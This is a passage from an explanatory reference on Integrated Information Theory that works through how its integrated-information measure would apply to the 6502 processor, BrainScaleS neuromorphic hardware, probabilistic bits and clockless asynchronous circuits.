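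A programmer can avoid this instruction, but a TPM has to include every state an experimenter could put the chip in. The simulator gives one definite result, while the real TPM entry for at least one bit is a probability between 0 and 1. Under the revised measure, a reliable bit has a φs of around 10⁻²⁰ ibits, but an accumulator bit might reach a few tenths of an ibit while this instruction runs.

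All the gates share a power supply, so when one switches, it slightly lowers the voltage available to the others. Influence therefore runs in both directions between all parts of the chip, through connections the diagram does not show.

By a rough estimate, they probably add little φs at the level of wires. With the inverter's simplified component values and a step of a tenth of a wire's time constant, a charging wire has a 10.5% chance of switching from 0 to 1. If the supply drops by 1%, the chance falls to 10.3%, a difference of about 0.003 ibits. Wires that have settled do not change state. Adding more charging wires raises the total only a little, because the formula multiplies the loss by the probability of the whole next state, which falls by about a tenth with each such wire. The total peaks at about 0.01 ibits, while one wire alone can have 0.77. Influence between neighbouring wires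 is stronger but has the same weakness, as the NAND gate showed, and the clock network mostly sends influence one way.

The electrons that make up the wires are a harder case. They repel one another, so influence runs in both directions, and no clock separates their interactions. The argument from sparse wiring therefore doesn't apply to them. If some group of electrons had a higher φs than any set of wires overlapping it, IIT's exclusion rule would make that group the complex. Each wire would also need a new test, because a modeller who takes electrons as the finest units has to treat a wire as a macro unit made of them.

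There is reason to expect a higher φs with wires as the units than with electrons. Thermal motion makes each electron unpredictable, while the voltage of several hundred together is reliable, and under IIT 4.0 grouping unreliable parts can raise φs. For IIT to hold, something similar must happen in the brain, where Marshall and colleagues expect the units with the highest φs to match the spatial and temporal resolution of conscious perception, not that of molecules. But the rule requires comparing the φs values, so this expectation doesn't settle which units are correct. The argument for wires is also weaker under the revised measure, which penalises reliability.

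Even if electrons did have the higher φs, the chip's computation would not give it a rich experience. A similar piece of silicon that computed nothing might score just as high. Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT already implies something close to this, because its complexes fill all of space. Every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex, and most complexes have almost no conscious content. In their view, the question is whether a chip contains anything more than this "dust".

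### Whether anyone has calculated a real system

Barrett and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nobody had computed IIT's quantities for a realistic model of any physical system. The published examples they had in mind consist of a finite number of two-state units that update together and have no internal parts. Real neurons and transistors have parts at every scale down to particles. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to search all the possible grains, and anyone who tried would first have to solve the problem of memory.

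A calculation on the 6502 simulator would come closer to describing a real object than one on the 117-unit computer, because each of the simulator's switches exists in the physical chip. But the simulator has no voltages between 0 and 1, no delays, and only one step length, so the result would still describe a simplified version of the chip at a single grain.

Marshall and colleagues agree that φs is hard to compute for large systems. For artificial systems, they think the main obstacle is the number of states, cuts and sets of units to search, rather than obtaining the TPM. They propose testing only the most promising cuts, or sampling cuts at random and reporting φs with a confidence interval. They would estimate the errors by comparing these results with exact values for small networks and extrapolating to larger ones.

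Barrett and colleagues would accept an estimate as an approximation only if the exact quantity exists and the error has a known limit. They argue that brain measurements inspired by IIT fail this standard and should be called proxies, just as a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. A clocked chip comes closer to meeting the standard than a brain does, because φs has a definite value for the chip's register bits at one step per cycle, and that value can in principle be approximated. However, exact calculations can check the extrapolated error limits only on small networks, so the limits may not hold for billions of transistors.

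### Restating the theory in fields

Barrett and colleagues have a more basic objection to using discrete units. The most successful theories in physics, including general relativity, electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields in continuous time. Space and time may turn out to be discrete at very small scales, but IIT does not base its units on that possibility. They therefore argue that a theory of the fundamental physical basis of consciousness should be written in terms of fields, as Barrett first proposed in 2014.

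They suggest that the electromagnetic field is the best candidate, because it is the only fundamental field whose physics allows complex patterns to form. Neurons would still matter because they make such patterns possible in the brain. A field version of the theory might also suit experimental data better, since recordings of brain activity vary continuously.

For a chip, this would remove the need to divide voltages into 0 and 1 or to choose between gates and registers. It would also reopen the question of whether software matters, because a field depends on where charges are and a program changes which wires are charged. Two chips with the same logic diagram but different layouts would also have different fields. All the arguments based on wiring would need new work before they could apply to fields.

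The proposal does not yet include a formula. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a revised theory might have to use only the structure of a system's present state, which would avoid the problem of memory. They recognise that this would give less weight to causal mechanisms, though they argue that only a complex set of mechanisms can produce many complex states. The change would be large for digital circuits. Under the present theory, the binary and twisted counters differ because their bits would respond differently to interventions, even when both hold 00. A formula that used only the present state could distinguish them only by the layout of their circuits. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether any revision can be both well defined and compatible with physics.

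Marshall and colleagues set out a different view of physics in November 2025, before that paper appeared. IIT defines the physical as cause–effect power, so they do not treat space and time as fundamental and expect them to emerge from regularities in cause and effect. On this view, a theory does not need to begin with fields, because fields are descriptions of how things respond to interventions.

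This answers the charge that IIT conflicts with physics only if someone can show how continuous space, time and fields arise from discrete units, which Marshall and colleagues say they expect. It also doesn't help us choose the finest units of a 6502. Marshall and colleagues see a possible connection with quantum mechanics, where a system has a set of alternative outcomes before measurement, and they cite early work that applies IIT to quantum systems. That work may eventually help describe a chip below the level of transistors, but even a very short wire holds hundreds of electrons.

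## Analogue, noisy and clockless chips

The digital description of a processor relies on voltages that settle near two values, components that almost never make errors, and a shared clock. BrainScaleS, a research chip that imitates neurons, computes with continuous voltages. Probabilistic bits switch at random by design, and asynchronous circuits have no shared clock. Each removes one of a modeller's usual reasons for choosing particular units, states or time steps.

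### BrainScaleS

*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University with 512 neuron circuits, each with 256 synapse circuits. The chip's voltages obey the same equations as a standard model neuron, so it does not calculate a neuron's behaviour step by step.

Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, describe the circuit. A capacitor of up to about 2.5 picofarads holds a voltage that stands for the neuron's membrane potential. Four currents change this voltage:

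- A leak current pulls it back to a resting level.
- An input current arrives from the synapses.
- A feedback current grows exponentially as the voltage nears the firing threshold.
- An adaptation current, controlled by the voltage on a second capacitor, makes repeated firing harder.

When the capacitor's voltage reaches the threshold, the circuit sends out a pulse and resets the capacitor to a lower voltage. Digital circuits route the pulse to synapses on other neurons. Each synapse stores a 6-bit weight that sets the strength of the resulting current, according to *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024).

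The chip typically runs a thousand times faster than biology. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) gives a speedup of 1,000 to 10,000 times for the previous generation. Speed alone does not change φs, because a time step a thousand times shorter gives the same TPM.

States are harder to define in analogue chips. An inverter pushes almost every input to one end of its output range, so describing its output as 0 or 1 loses little information. A membrane capacitor has no such restoring action below the firing threshold, and its exact voltage determines when the next pulse comes.

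Suppose a steady current of 25 nanoamperes raises the voltage half a volt from reset to threshold in about 49 microseconds, and the cycle then repeats. The state is 1 when the voltage is in the upper half of its range and 0 when it is in the lower half. If every voltage within a half is equally likely, the state stays the same over a 6.3-microsecond step with probability 0.744. At that probability, a single unit's φs under the 2025 revision reaches its peak of 0.427 ibits.

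This calculation includes no noise, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the labels, which do not show how far the voltage has climbed. Mayner and colleagues count such uncertainty as differentiation in macro units. The latch reached a similar value only by counting combinations that designers avoid, whereas a neuron circuit passes through all its voltages in every cycle. But the two-state description has memory, because a capacitor that has just entered the upper half will certainly still be there one step later, while one that entered 24 microseconds ago will certainly have left.

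The choice of states also affects how strongly the neurons appear to influence one another. With the states above and a step of 0.1 microseconds, a neuron in the upper half has about a 0.4% chance of firing in each step, so cutting its connections to other neurons loses almost nothing. If the states are instead "pulse" and "no pulse", a silent neuron matters more, because setting it to "pulse" would change its neighbours. This fits Marshall and colleagues' prediction that silent neurons in brains still contribute to consciousness if they are able to fire. However, a table of pulses alone also has memory, because two silent neurons can be at different voltages.

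A whole neuron circuit is unlikely to pass the test for a macro unit. Its membrane and adaptation capacitors influence each other, but the wire that collects the synaptic currents affects the membrane voltage, and the membrane voltage does not affect the wire. A macro unit that includes this wire has a φs of zero. If the wire is in the background, noise replaces the signals from all but one of the neurons that feed it. The modeller therefore has to list the wire as a separate unit, like the output wire of the NAND gate.

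### The plan to analyse a neuromorphic chip

In their November 2025 proposal, Marshall and colleagues name BrainScaleS as a practical platform for testing whether a different computer architecture changes IIT's verdict. They would first model a neuromorphic computer and program it to reproduce the behaviour of a small target system, as Findlay and colleagues did with their 117-unit computer. They would then find the complexes in both systems and compare their cause-effect structures. They list three possible outcomes:

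- The chip has no meaningful cause-effect structure.
- It has a rich structure that is unrelated to the function it simulates.
- It has a rich structure that matches the target's.

The first outcome would extend IIT's conclusion about conventional computers to this chip. The second would imply that the chip is conscious but that its experience is unrelated to its program. The third would show that, under IIT, simulation and experience can occur together when the hardware has the right organisation. As with Hanson and Walker's tollbooths, none of these would test IIT itself.

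The proposal and two others, chosen from 56 applications, shared a $100,000 prize, according to Brock University's *Congratulations to Billy Marshall for Major Research Prize* (2025). In January 2026, Education News Canada's *Brock-led team explores framework for researching machine consciousness* (2026) still described it as a possible approach. Nobody appears to have published a result since.

The plan relies on deriving the TPM from the hardware's design, which is easier for a digital model than for BrainScaleS itself. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) gave one neuron circuit the same stimulus several times. The pulses from each run lined up at first, then drifted apart because of noise in the circuit. Finding settings that produce a chosen behaviour was also difficult. About 98% of randomly chosen settings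 gave no pulses or more than 40. The team trained a neural network on 600,000 recordings to estimate suitable settings.

BrainScaleS's wiring could make a difference because its neurons can form loops that no clock interrupts. Its noise could also raise φs under the revised measure. But neither effect has a definite size until a modeller chooses the states and the time step, and the proposal does not say how to turn the chip's continuous equations into a table of transition probabilities.

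### Probabilistic bits

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that switches randomly between two values, and its input controls the bias. *A full-stack view of probabilistic computing with p-bits* (Chowdhury, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2023) describes uses in optimisation and machine learning, where a network of p-bits samples many possible solutions.

Onizawa and Hanyu (2026), in *A Unified Performance-Cost Landscape of Parallel p-bit Ising Machines*, give the switching rule. If the two values are +1 and −1 and the input is I, the next value is +1 with probability

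½ × (1 + tanh I).

An input of zero gives a fair coin toss, and a large positive input makes +1 almost certain. The input is usually a weighted sum of the values of other p-bits, plus a constant.

A p-bit with only a constant input has a φs of zero, because its next value does not depend on its present one. If its only input is instead its own value, fed back with weight J, it keeps that value with probability ½ × (1 + tanh J), whichever value it has. The following figures are this reference's own calculation from the switching rule and the formulas for a single unit.

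| Self-coupling J | Chance of keeping its value | φs, IIT 4.0 | φs, 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 0.533 | 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.720 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.026 |

The revised measure peaks at a self-coupling of about 0.53. At a self-coupling of 2, the p-bit behaves almost like an ordinary memory bit, and its φs is close to zero again.

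Some p-bits need no feedback wire to reach the peak. In one design, heat makes a tiny magnet flip between two directions, and a transistor circuit reads the direction as a voltage. *CMOS + stochastic nanomagnets* (2023) reports measurements on five such p-bits. It plots the waiting times for one of them, which followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of flipping did not depend on how long the magnet had been in its present state. Unlike a clocked register, an unbiased device of this kind can be described as a two-state Markov process at any step length. If it is read at intervals of 0.36 times its average waiting time, each reading matches the previous one with probability 0.744.

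The reliable latch reaches the same peak φs, but only with a time step of 380 years. For a magnet that flips about once a nanosecond, φs peaks at a step of about a third of a nanosecond. Noise therefore determines the step length at which a single bit's φs peaks, but not the peak value.

#### Where the randomness comes from

Many p-bits are imitations built from ordinary digital logic. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a million of them built on 18 reconfigurable digital chips. Their random numbers come from shift registers, circuits that produce a random-looking but fixed sequence of bits. Like the pseudo-random numbers considered for the 117-unit computer, these sequences are deterministic, so φs under the revised measure stays close to zero over a single update. A magnetic p-bit and its digital imitation can therefore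 follow the same switching rule but have different φs values.

#### The order of updates

The behaviour of a p-bit network also depends on the order in which its bits update. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that two connected p-bits should not update at the same time, because the network may then sample from the wrong distribution. Suppose A and B are connected and A always updates first. If a step covers only A's update, A responds to B while B keeps its value, so A has no effect on B and the pair's φs is zero.

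If a step covers both updates, A's old value is lost before B reads it. Of the two old values, only B's affects the new ones, and B's new value also depends on A's new one. With a coupling of 0.61 and B at +1, both bits end at +1 with probability 0.60, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.50, so the table violates conditional independence.

Updating both bits at once removes these problems, and at the same coupling the pair's φs under the revised measure is about 0.75 ibits. But designers have a reason to avoid simultaneous updates. Onizawa and Hanyu found in simulations that when too many connected p-bits updated together, they switched back and forth as a group and failed to settle on good solutions.

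Clockless p-bits can avoid this problem. In *Autonomous Probabilistic Coprocessing with Petaflips per Second*, Sutton, Faria and colleagues (2019) let each p-bit flip at any time, but make the time between its flips long compared with the time a signal takes to reach the other bits. Each step in their model lasts as long as this signal delay, and a bit's chance of flipping in a step is 1 − e^(−s). Here s is a base rate multiplied by e^(−I) if the bit is at +1 and by e^(I) if it is at −1, where I is the bit's input. A base rate of 1/4 was low enough for a grid of 8,100 p-bits to behave correctly.

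With that rate, a coupling of 1 and both bits at +1, each of two connected bits keeps its value with probability 0.91. Under the revised measure, the pair has a φs of 0.27 ibits and either bit alone has 0.13. Under IIT 4.0, the values are 0.45 and 0.28. The pair is therefore a complex at this step, although a single bit might score higher at a longer one. The signal delay also gives a physical reason for choosing the step length. If the step is shorter than the delay, a bit may still be responding to an earlier value of its neighbour, so its next value depends on more than the current state. A longer step gives one bit time to respond to the other's flip, which makes their next values dependent on each other.

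### Circuits without a shared clock

In asynchronous logic, each part of a circuit signals to its neighbours when it has finished. One common scheme uses two wires for each bit. A 1 on the first wire means that the bit is 1, a 1 on the second means that it is 0, and two 0s mean that no data has arrived. The transfer of one value, called a handshake, then has four stages:

1. The sender puts a value on the wires.
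2. The receiver detects that every bit has arrived, stores the value and raises an acknowledgement wire.
3. The sender sees the acknowledgement and returns the data wires to 0.
4. The receiver lowers the acknowledgement wire, and the next transfer can begin.

The timing comes from the gates themselves, so a slow gate delays the transfer but does not corrupt it.

In a clocked chain of registers, data can flow in one direction only, which gives a φs of zero. In an asynchronous chain, the acknowledgement wires change the causal structure by making every stage also affect the one before it.

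In a ring of three control gates, each gate takes the value of the gate before it if its two neighbours differ, and otherwise keeps its own value. From 100 the ring moves to 110, 010, 011, 001, 101 and back to 100. Only one gate changes at a time, so the order is the same however long each gate takes. If a step is one such change, the ring has a φs of 0.83 ibits under the published version of IIT 4.0, and no single gate or pair has any. Under the preprint's treatment of the background, one gate alone has 1 ibit. Single wires can also approach 1 ibit over very short steps because they hold their charge, so the ring probably does not have the highest φs when all step lengths are compared.

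Under the revised measure, the ring's φs is zero if each step is one change of state, because the next state is certain. If each step is instead a fixed number of picoseconds, variation in the gate's delay makes it uncertain whether the change has happened yet, and φs can be above zero. Whether this noise affects φs therefore depends on how the modeller defines a step.

In larger circuits, no definition of a step works well. In a ring of six gates in state 100100, the second and fifth gates are both about to change, and neither waits for the other. If a step is one change, exactly one of them switches, so their next states are not independent. If a step has a fixed length, the next state depends on how long each gate has been about to switch, which the present values do not show. This is because real gates have fairly regular delays, unlike the magnets, whose chance of flipping does not depend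 on the past. A fast part of the chip may also complete several handshakes while a slow part completes one, but φs requires one table with the same step for all units.

A smaller machine built by Aadit and colleagues shows that such delays can matter. It spreads 50,653 p-bits over six chips, each with its own clock, and the chips exchange the values of p-bits on their boundaries. When the p-bits updated too quickly for the links between chips to keep up, they used outdated values from neighbouring chips, and the machine's solutions improved more slowly per round of updates. With the links disconnected, clock speed made no difference to each chip's results, so the team attributed the slowdown to the outdated values. A table listing only the present values of the p-bits would omit the values in transit and those each chip last received. The description would then have memory, and φs would be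 undefined unless the modeller added units for these values.
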